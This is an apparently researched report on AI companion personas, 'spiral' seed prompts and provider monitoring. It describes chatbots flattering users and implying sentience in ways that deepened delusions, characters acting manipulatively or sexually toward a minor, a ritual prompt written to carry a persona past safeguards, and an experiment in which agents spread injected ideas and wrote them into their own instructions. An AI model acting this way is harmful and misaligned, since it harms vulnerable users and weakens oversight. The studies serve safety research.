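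Lee and Joseph conclude that the significant majority of Character.AI appears to be "relatively benign fanfiction". This was their impression, not a measured share, but the part about fan fiction is probably right. About 54% of the greetings or character names included a name linked to a fictional world or a celebrity's following. Under a stricter rule that rarely made mistakes, the share was 25.5%. Both rules missed many cases. In small hand-checked samples, people recognised a fandom in half of the characters where the program had found none, in 65% of those with a single one-word match, and in all of those that met the stricter rule. Applying these rates to the whole collection gives

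0.46 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.65 + 0.255 × 1 ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds. Animated series, including anime, were the most popular source. About a tenth of the chats with fandom characters involved imitations of real people, such as K-pop singers and YouTubers.

Lee and Joseph didn't see the conversations that followed the greetings, so it is harder to judge whether the characters are benign. Many greetings set up shy school romances. Others introduced therapists, jealous or abusive boyfriends, or someone who catches the user self-harming and comforts them. The greetings also gave the user a role, which annotators judged less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. Lee and Joseph point out that much romance fiction has the same imbalance, but its readers don't usually play the bullied character themselves.

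### Moving a companion to a new model

Many people develop a companion gradually in an ordinary chatbot, without a character card. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. About 37% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI. More posts described relationships that had begun by accident, often while the user was working on something else, than relationships the user had sought.

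The researchers used a computer to sort the posts by meaning into six clusters. These were pictures of couples (19.9%), relationships with ChatGPT (18.3%), dating and romance (17.0%), coping with model updates and loss (16.7%), introductions of partners (16.5%) and community support (11.6%).

The posts about updates include many reactions to OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to make GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and remove GPT-4o from the standard menu. OpenAI later restored GPT-4o for paying users. One member was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5. Others said they had moved a companion to GPT-5, and explained how.

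One member suggested having the companion describe its own style in detail, saving the description and putting it in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which the model reads in every chat. The member called the saved text "voice DNA". Another member recommended keeping copies of important conversations, building a customised version of ChatGPT and retelling shared stories to the new model.

These members were sharing a method more than a character. Two people who follow the same advice end up with different descriptions because their companions differ. A search for repeated text might find the advice on Reddit but would miss most of the personas people preserved with it.

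It is unclear how well the method works. Pataranutaporn and colleagues relied on members' accounts and didn't compare replies from before and after a move. A model's description of its own style may also leave out whatever made the replies feel familiar. In a later study, one user wanted the old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another said they could recreate a character on a different service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

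### From romance to technical problems

People discussing AI romance increasingly write about problems with updates and rules. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from July 2017 to August 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual use of a chatbot. Technical issues made up 31% of the posts and platform rules 26%. Only 6% were mainly affectionate accounts of a relationship.

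The odds that a post was about platform rules rose by 36% a year, while the odds that it gave an affectionate account fell by 30% a year. Posts about strange or unwanted chatbot behaviour also became relatively less common, while posts about personal consequences, such as addiction or shame, became more common.

Part of this change may come from the mix of forums in the data. Five forums about Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts, and in 2017 the only forum in the data was r/replika. The statistical models included the year but not the forum, so they can't separate a change in people's concerns from the arrival of Character.AI's users. People are also more likely to ask strangers for help when something breaks than when a relationship is going well.

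### What a persona changes in the answers

A character card can give a model a name, a way of talking and a relationship with the user. The card's effect on what the model will and won't do is harder to measure and depends heavily on the model.

In the largest recent test, *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) created 1,300 situations, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Each situation combined an invented user, a character card written to suit that user, and a scene that could draw out one specific harmful behaviour. They had GPT-4o write the cards and suggested roles to it, such as mentor, roommate, rival, ex-partner and possessive lover.

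Liao and colleagues ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns with each of ten models. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and pressed for the harmful behaviour, while the model under test received only the card and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the character had behaved harmfully at any point, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones in a check of 390 conversations (kappa 0.95).

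| Model playing the character | Unsafe conversations, one turn | Unsafe conversations, seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 28.1% |

In the seven-turn test, the least safe model failed more than ten times as often as the safest one with the same cards. Moving a character to another model may therefore change its limits as well as how it talks.

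A longer conversation gives characters more chances to fail, and one failure was enough to count, so the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% doesn't by itself show that characters get worse as a conversation goes on. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, and 44% later. As a share of all conversations, new failures came to about 4.6% at the first reply, 5.6% at each of the next two and 3.1% at each of the last four, so the risk per reply didn't keep rising. These figures depend on which replies the judge cited, and it may have missed some early failures, since 4.6% is less than half the rate in the one-turn test.

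These percentages don't estimate how often companions misbehave in ordinary use. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user because it provoked the most failures. In a smaller trial, the overall rate was 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. Some of the failures are also debatable. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 27% of the conversations about infidelity, averaged over the four lengths, but this category includes a companion who expresses love for somebody else, which the user might want in a story about an unfaithful partner.

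The test can't show how much the cards contributed, because Liao and colleagues didn't run the same scenes without them. They also report results by kind of harm instead of by role, so it is unknown whether a possessive lover is riskier than a mentor.

### Comfort and dependence

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe their companions as good for them more often than harmful. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify the posts and found that 25.4% reported a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. Reduced loneliness was mentioned in 12.2% of posts and better mental health in 6.2%. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to a companion was restful and left more energy for human friends.

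Of the same posts, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence, 4.3% avoidance of real relationships and 1.7% suicidal thoughts. The ratio of benefit to harm can't be generalized to all companion users, because these were the most popular posts in a forum that exists to support such relationships, and people who had quit or regretted theirs had little reason to post there. A second language model's classifications agreed only moderately with the first's, so the smaller percentages are especially uncertain.

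Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for similar accounts from teenagers. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They used a language model to classify, from the text, whether each poster was probably aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct by the researchers' standard, but nobody verified the posters' ages.

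Some users said a chatbot was there when parents, friends or therapists weren't. One found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a character than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt.

Other users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One kept using the chatbot instead of studying for exams, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. Some characters acted upset when the user planned to be away, which resembles the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in companion apps. One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

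Characters also failed to keep the roles users had given them. One user who had set up a character as a parent reported that it kept making the relationship sexual, and another said that a character continued sexual behaviour after learning that the user was underage. An author's description of a character as caring therefore does not guarantee that it will treat a stranger that way.

Namvarpour and colleagues can't say how common these experiences are, because they searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and prompted the model that picked out quotations to look for dependence. The accounts they collected do show that the same feature, such as constant availability, can comfort someone who has nobody to talk to at night and make it easier for someone else to stop talking to people.

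### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI announced on 12 October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid. Begeek's *Character.AI au bord du gouffre* (2026) advised users to back up their data quickly. People who keep character cards as files can load them into another program, but characters stored only on Character.AI's servers could disappear with the site.

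Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the auction for Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, is backing the bidder, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

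Existing adult users are supposed to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 won't go to the buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that at least 2.1 million of an estimated 21 million users in the sale are minors, and that 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale. In its statement, the company doesn't explain what will happen to public characters that minors created. If these count as associated data, adults could lose characters they have used for years.

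The buyer would also control the models behind the remaining characters. Harrison Dupré describes a company that spent heavily on running its platform and never earned enough to cover its costs, so a new owner would have good reason to switch to a cheaper model. The switch could change how millions of characters behave at once, even though the text their creators wrote would stay the same.

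## Seed prompts and the "spiral" personas

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users reported that a character had appeared by itself during their conversations, without a character card. It described itself as awakened and talked about consciousness, recursion (a process that feeds its results back into itself) and "the Spiral", a symbol of unity and growing self-awareness among AIs. Some of these users then posted prompts meant to call up a similar character in other people's chatbots.

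The best-known description of spiral personas comes from the software engineer Adele Lopez, who read through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). She found almost nothing that matched the pattern before January 2025, a small number of cases over the next few months, and a sharp increase at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began in GPT-4o, though other models could keep a persona going once it existed.

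Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text these users wrote with their chatbots. Seeds are short prompts they posted for others to paste. Spores are records of a single persona, detailed enough to restore it in a new chat or on another model. Spores resemble character cards, and most people kept them for personal use, much as members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI saved descriptions of their companions.

### How the cycle is supposed to work

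Lopez describes a typical case month by month from April to August 2025, but warns that the order and timing varied a lot. Her account implies a cycle with five steps.

1. A user comes to believe that ChatGPT has awakened. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting a seed.
2. The user introduces the persona on Reddit forums about AI sentience, usually with a long statement that ChatGPT wrote. The account's earlier interests fade.
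3. The user and the persona start a project. They may write seeds, spores or manifestos, campaign for AI rights, or set up a forum, Discord server or website.
4. The user passes messages between the persona and other people's personas, sometimes in emoji or code. In some cases ChatGPT ends up writing nearly everything the account posts.
5. Somebody else finds a seed, pastes it into a chatbot and gets a persona too.

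Lopez has the least evidence for the fifth step, without which there would only be many separate cases. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, which people in these communities considered less likely to produce such personas. About half worked, in the sense that the persona had "the right sort of vibe".

Lopez's test was informal. She doesn't say how many seeds she tried, and she judged the results herself, knowing what she was looking for. If she tried six and three worked, the true success rate could be from about 12% to 88%. She also had no comparison prompt, so a plain request to play a mystical AI might have worked just as well.

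A commenter on her essay made a rough comparison of two kinds of text. Text from a website that generates meaningless New Age prose made two models answer in a similar mystical style. A word-by-word scramble of two esoteric books had no such effect on any model the commenter tried. Models may therefore need fairly coherent mystical text to respond this way, but it doesn't have to be designed as a seed.

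### How far the evidence goes

By September 2025, Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit, and she guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives her later estimate of roughly 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, across Reddit, X, Discord, LinkedIn and Substack. She put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000.

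She found her cases through people's posts about their personas, so she can't tell how often such a persona leads its user to post. One commenter pointed out that most people write little or nothing online, so if having a persona doesn't make them post more, over a million people could have had one without telling anybody.

Her risk factors have a similar weakness. She lists heavy cannabis use and psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But she had no comparison group, such as other Redditors who wrote about ChatGPT just as often, so she can't say how much more common these traits were among people with spiral personas. Nobody else checked which accounts she counted.

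The surge in April also doesn't establish that seeds were spreading, since GPT-4o could start new cases without one. If it started 100 cases a week and each case led to 0.2 others through seeds, the weekly total would settle at

100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125 cases

Only a fifth of these cases would come from copying. With a reproduction number (R) of 0.8, the total would be 500, and four-fifths would come from copying. You can't tell from a count of cases whether R is low with many spontaneous cases or high with few.

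Events in August 2025 suggest that R was low. Lopez saw the activity slow noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August, even though seeds still seemed to work on GPT-5. If seeds had been driving the growth, losing one model should have mattered less. However, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and in September Lopez thought the number of cases was still rising, though more slowly.

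The posts also seem to have had few readers. Brinsa (2026), summarising a report by The Verge in *A Religion With No Church*, writes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. But The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone on people with similar visions who connected on Reddit and Discord and worked together to spread their beliefs. People who meet because they already have a persona would make the community larger without adding any cases.

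### Other explanations

Sycophancy and memory could account for much of the timing. Lopez doubts that the notoriously flattering late-April version of GPT-4o started the surge, because the surge came first. She suspects an update on 27 March instead. ChatGPT gained its memory of past chats on 10 April, also slightly too late to have started the surge, but users credited it with helping, and it would let a persona carry over between conversations without a spore. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) call the sycophantic period an unintentional natural experiment, since a number of people in these communities date their change of outlook to it. They add that nobody has yet measured the size of the supposed spike.

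The personas may also be a result of role-play. One commenter on Lopez's essay compared the model to a convex mirror that enlarges the user's half-formed ideas. If a conversation suggests that a lonely AI is waking up, a dramatic speech by that AI is a likely continuation. Role-play fits Lopez's observation that some personas opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did, but it doesn't explain why so many people got spirals in particular.

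The imagery may come from older material. Commenters traced the ideas to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, to the Google engineer who believed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and to experiments in which people left models to talk to each other. One commenter had been collecting models' mystical writing about themselves since long before GPT-4o and listed many of the same themes. Pollak and colleagues also draw a parallel with tulpas, imaginary companions that people train themselves to experience as independent. Training a tulpa normally takes months because the person has to imagine both sides of every conversation, whereas a chatbot supplies the other side immediately.

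Lopez thinks the major themes arose independently in most cases. Some users were upset to find their insights in other people's posts and assumed someone had stolen them. Many personas also used the word "ache" for what seems to be their lack of continuity between chats, a usage she had not seen in human writing about AI. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) replies that similar reports are good evidence only if the sources are independent, but chatbots learn from largely the same text and their users read each other's posts. It suggests asking models from before March 2025 neutral questions about the end of a chat. If they also wrote about an ache, the spiral posts couldn't have caused it.

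Commenters also disagree about how much information a seed carries. One compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits little information because the other protein could already take that shape. A seed might likewise trigger a style the model already had. But another commenter reported that a short "personality sigil" had recreated the same persona on models from several companies, though reasoning models tended to drop it. That report is one person's recollection of a months-long altered state that the commenter came to think resembled mania. A fairer test would give several different seeds to each of several models, then ask judges who didn't know which seed or model was used whether the personas varied more with the seed or with the model.

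Users may have posted the texts for their own reasons. A commenter argued that Lopez described the texts closely but said little about what people believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped in a chatbot has an obvious reason to publish its appeals, just as many people reposted the health-care status on Facebook because they cared about the uninsured. The commenter called this misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

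Lopez accepted that altruism and curiosity were common motives, but thought the chatbots had also given people an inflated sense of their own importance. Others replied that the chatbots had probably reinforced a feeling people already had. Interviews could help settle this, but Lopez's essay doesn't include any.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

Lopez uses "parasite" to mean a persona that harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and also leads the user to create more personas. She thinks this describes most of the cases, though she found others that were harmless or even helpful. The word doesn't imply a plan, since biological parasites don't have one, and her best guess is that the behaviour mostly arose without one.

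*Persona Parasitology* asks what we should expect to see if the comparison to parasites is right. It argues that what gets copied is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is only a symptom of this pattern. A persona's kindness is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is harmless.

In biology, how a parasite spreads affects how much it harms its host. By analogy, the essay expects personas that depend on a private relationship to tend to leave users healthy enough to keep talking. Personas that spread through public posts can do more harm and still spread, and those that spread through text aimed at training data can do the most, because the user only has to upload it once. Personas that get people to post a lot should therefore be more harmful than private companions.

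The essay makes four main predictions.

- Distinct strains will develop for different platforms, audiences and ways of spreading.
- Behaviours that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity, will outlast decorative features such as spirals.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will replace them within months.
- The cases will divide into mild and severe ones, with fewer in between.

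Under the essay's first prediction, a phenomenon that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody seems to have published a count that would settle whether it does. TechRepublic and Brinsa were still describing a single movement centred on the Spiral in August and September 2026, which goes against the prediction. But reporters who look for spiralism will mostly find personas that talk about spirals, and would miss a strain that had stopped mentioning them.

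The essay also allows for the predictions to fail without refuting the comparison. It says strains may take longer to separate if few people are affected, and these texts can mix far more freely than a parasite's genes. The fourth prediction is especially hard to check because the mild cases are supposed to be ones "we never hear about".

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* preferred to compare the personas to gurus. Vague spiritual language is common in training text and keeps some people talking, so a company that trains a chatbot for engagement or approval could produce it without any seed prompts. On this view, the personas should become rarer when companies change how they train their models, whatever people post on Reddit.

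### The private conversations of 19 users

Public posts rarely include the conversations that led up to them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained such conversations from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. In the title, "spiral" means a worsening delusion, not the personas Lopez described, although the two overlap.

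The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples from the logs and drafted 53 codes for user and chatbot behavior, which they then reduced to 28. A Google model scored every message against each code from 0 to 10, and for most codes a score of 7 or more counted as a match. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57). The raters' agreement with one another was only slightly higher (kappa 0.61). Errors matter most for rare codes. The researchers confirmed 82 of the 133 messages that the model marked as violent thoughts.

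Users showed delusional thinking in about 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 people had treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Nine had discussed AI sentience at length, and nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel.

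Moore and colleagues point out that the sample isn't representative. They also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so we can't tell from the study how often chatbot use leads to delusions. They had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but without knowing how much other people used it, we can't conclude that it was more dangerous than other models.

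The order of the messages gives some support to the idea that the chatbot mirrors the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the next three messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation also tended to continue for more than twice as many messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more romantic.

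One of the 19 users used a text much like a spore. During sexual role-play, this user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into many conversations, revising it over time. The chatbot then told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Six of the 19 logs included rituals, and Moore and colleagues describe people using coded messages to check that a new session still contained "their" chatbot.

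A provider that searched for repeated text would find many copies of this ritual message, all from one account. The user doesn't seem to have shared it, so it wasn't a prompt template and its reproduction number was zero. The study has no data on how many of the 19 had started with someone else's seed prompt, because none of the 28 codes covered this.

### An experiment with AI agents

Researchers can't ethically give people a seed prompt and wait to see whether they become deluded, but they can run a similar test on AI agents, models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could spread between agents through ordinary messages. Anthropic employs two of the researchers and funded the other two as fellows, and its Claude models were among those they tested.

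In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project and each had 30 turns. One agent's instructions told it to spread a particular idea, and it could only send messages. The other five had ordinary programming tasks. At the end, they learned that their context was about to be wiped and could save notes for later. Another model then scored the notes from 0 to 3 for commitment to the idea, and only a 3 counted as adoption.

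To improve the texts, the researchers ran each version four times, measured how well the idea spread, and had the model Kimi K2.5 write new variants based on the results. They typically repeated this for nine generations. Players in Tensor Trust similarly reused attacks that had worked, but here the researchers chose which texts to keep.

Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily than harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people. Google's Gemini 3 Flash adopted both kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted only the harmless ones, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted AI supremacy. The selection process may explain some of the difference between models, because the researchers refined the final harmful texts only on Gemini, having first tried Haiku, which always refused. Few ideas of either kind spread far when the first agent could reach only one other agent directly.

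A second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each and then lost their context, so the idea survived only if the second agent had saved it in a file. That agent then met a new one. Some of these texts asked for an action, which ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. In 88% of cases, infected agents saved the text in a file that became part of their standing instructions, and they passed it on 55% of the time. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and passed it on 17% of the time. The average is

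0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

An infected agent would therefore have to meet about two others for R to reach 1. The more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted infection completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5.

As with Facebook statuses, copying changed some of the messages. Agents often put an idea into their own words, and after several steps a text about American dominance had become one about the importance of Linux computers. It kept spreading even though the original idea was gone. The texts that lasted best included an instruction to copy them word for word.

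Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers selected new texts to get past it. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to remove the text. Having a task to do also reduced the spread, mostly because it distracted infected agents from passing the text on.

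### Why the texts sound alike

Many of the selected texts mentioned resonance, echoes, persistence and consciousness, in a style that Lopez's readers would recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona". It appeared in texts about whales as well as AI.

Selection could have favoured this language because it spreads well, or Kimi K2.5 could have been writing that way from the start. To find out, the researchers had it write ten new texts for each idea without selection, once with the original instructions and once with instructions that left out suggestive details, such as agents having their context wiped.

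| Theme | New texts, original instructions | New texts, neutral instructions | Texts after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |
| Invented technical claims | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Resonance | 29% | 23% | 22% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came largely from the model that wrote the texts. Nearly every other model the researchers tried wrote in a similar way. When the researchers removed this language, harmful texts spread less well on average, but some texts without it also spread well.

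*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports similar imagery from an experiment that did not instruct the model to spread an idea. When Gemini repeatedly modified itself in the experiment's "happiness" mode, it adopted named personas and kept returning to the same few. In one run, the Weaver, the Prism and the Resonator each appeared three times and the Gardener four times. In another mode, it produced no named personas.

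Both results fit the comparison with prions, since the models produced this style without a seed prompt from a user. But these models are recent enough that their training text may include thousands of posts about the Spiral, so only tests of older models could show whether the style came before the posts.

### From agents to people

Spread between agents doesn't establish that seeds spread between people. The agents received every message automatically, usually had nothing else to do, and could rewrite their own instructions. A person has to notice a seed, paste it, get a persona, take it seriously and then post a seed as well. If 200 people see a post, 5% of them try the seed, it works for half of those, and 2% of the people with a new persona post a seed, then

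R = 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1

The true rates are unknown, but every extra step lowers R.

Even between agents, the spread depended on the setting. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the same selection method failed to find a text that spread there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts diluted the message. The researchers also found several attempts to spread ideas this way on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

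The experiments could also underestimate the risk to people, because the agents had no months-long relationship with the persona and no wish to feel chosen. Lopez has considered a trial in which people who understood the risks would talk to a seeded persona for a fixed time. She expects explaining the risks would put off or protect most of the people who might otherwise be affected, so the results would be hard to apply to anyone else.

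### Manifestos as training data

Some users hoped their posts would reach future chatbots, which could happen even if no person read them. According to Lopez, many of their manifestos were explicitly meant to get spiralism into the training data of later models. Brinsa remarks that some users seemed to be addressing future training datasets more than living people.

For this to work, an AI company would have to collect the manifesto and keep it after filtering. The training data would have to include enough such text to change the model, and the change would have to survive the later training that makes it a polite assistant. The new model would then have to produce personas whose users posted more manifestos.

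The best evidence concerns the middle of this sequence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. More text about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. However, the researchers deliberately added controlled amounts of text that wasn't about spirals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few thousand Reddit accounts could have a noticeable effect.

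A very small amount of text can sometimes spread a false fact. Pollak and colleagues cite an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers, which chatbots later told users was real. But almost nothing else had been written about that disease, whereas models are trained on an enormous amount of text about AI. A chatbot that searches the web could also have found the papers without being trained on them.

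*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes an example of how a model could continue the cycle. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on text in the style of a "bliss" persona, then had it continue ordinary openings, such as a sentence about finishing a fellowship in nonprofit leadership. One result was a spiral manifesto that included a seed and a request to share it. A model trained on that document would be learning from another model's seed. The title suggests that the effects of such a loop would usually not build up, since "idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect.

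Nobody seems to have shown that posted manifestos have changed a commercial chatbot. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a new model that talks about spirals could have learned this from the manifestos, news reports about them or much older mystical writing. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts and one without, and asking both the same neutral questions. This would be expensive but would measure the effect directly.

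Lopez recommends that companies remove spiral content from training data, and would also like them to remove all discussion of consciousness, so that a model's statements about its own awareness would be better evidence. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* objects to the second proposal because a model with no words for consciousness couldn't report being conscious even if it were. Removing only the spiral posts would be a smaller loss, but one of Lopez's commenters doubted the effect would last, since the older ideas behind the posts would remain in the data and could recombine in another form.

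## Should providers track template families?

Only OpenAI could find out how many people have pasted a spiral seed into ChatGPT and what happened in those conversations. Under one proposal, providers would count how often each widely used template family appears in their traffic, test what it does to the answers, and respond if it does harm.

A provider could respond to a template family by changing the model, warning users, acting against their accounts or telling other companies. Each response requires different information and has different consequences if the provider makes a mistake.

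| Step | What the provider needs | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a family | Conversations from many users, without their names | A misleading figure |
| Testing it | The template and some invented conversations | Staff miss a harmful template or worry about a harmless one |
| Changing the model | Test results | Worse answers for everyone |
| Warning users | The text a user has just pasted | A pointless warning |
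| Acting against accounts | Conversations linked to a particular account | An innocent person loses access |
| Sharing findings | The template, or information about its users | Other companies repeat the error |

### What OpenAI and Google do now

OpenAI describes its monitoring only in general terms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a short code computed from each item with the codes of known items. Trained staff review what these systems flag, considering the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. OpenAI can ban the user, who can appeal, and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, such as warnings and account limits.

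Blocklists and hash-matching could in principle find unedited copies of a template, but OpenAI doesn't mention templates in either statement. It apparently added a safeguard against DAN-style prompts in November 2023, which suggests that it had collected some of the best-known ones. It could have taken them from Reddit without counting prompts in users' chats.

Google has published the closest thing to a count. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled Gemini conversations from 90 days in early 2026 in which people used Google's Nano Banana image models. About 2.1 million of these fitted one of five categories, such as marketing or recreation. Software grouped them into clusters by subject, and the researchers worked from the clusters' titles and summaries without seeing any images or individual prompts.

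To find the viral trends, the researchers went through the recreation clusters and kept the 375 that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. Unlike the view counts for TikTok trends, these clusters represent actual use. But the method can't give early warning of a trend, because someone must already have written about it. It also groups people who pasted a template with people who asked for the same kind of picture in their own words, and one trend may span several clusters. The researchers aimed to describe how people use the tool and didn't look for harm.

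### How Clio works

Anthropic has described its system, Clio, in much more detail (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It designed Clio to show what people use the chatbot Claude for without staff reading their conversations. Suppose someone pastes the God prompt into Claude and gets an analysis of their hidden fears.

1. Claude reads the conversation and summarises it in a phrase such as "the user asks for an analysis of their personality". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
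2. Software converts the summary into an embedding and groups it with similar summaries from other conversations.
3. The system discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

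Staff see only the clusters that remain after all five steps, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented chats whose subjects the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would have cost only about half a million dollars at 2024 prices.

Clio is less suited to counting templates because its first step discards the wording. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on WildChat, they found many requests for image-generation prompts. Grouping the requests by topic doesn't show that a single Midjourney template accounted for many of them.

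Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size may be random. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. To count a template family, a provider would do better to start with one of the text-matching rules that researchers have used on WildChat, then use a system like Clio to describe what people did with the template.

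### The version that can identify accounts

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to look for abuse. It omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link its results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised people can see these results.

This version of Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that the company doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of this kind and acted because of the coordination. They add that simple text matching would have missed several of the abuse attempts Clio caught.

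This is the clearest published example of a provider finding something like a template family in its traffic and acting on it. It also shows how tracking could go wrong. If thousands of people copy a role-play prompt from the same website, their conversations will share a complex structure too, even though they haven't coordinated. Staff would need other evidence, such as when the accounts were created or whether they send messages faster than a person could. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe the evidence that convinced Anthropic.

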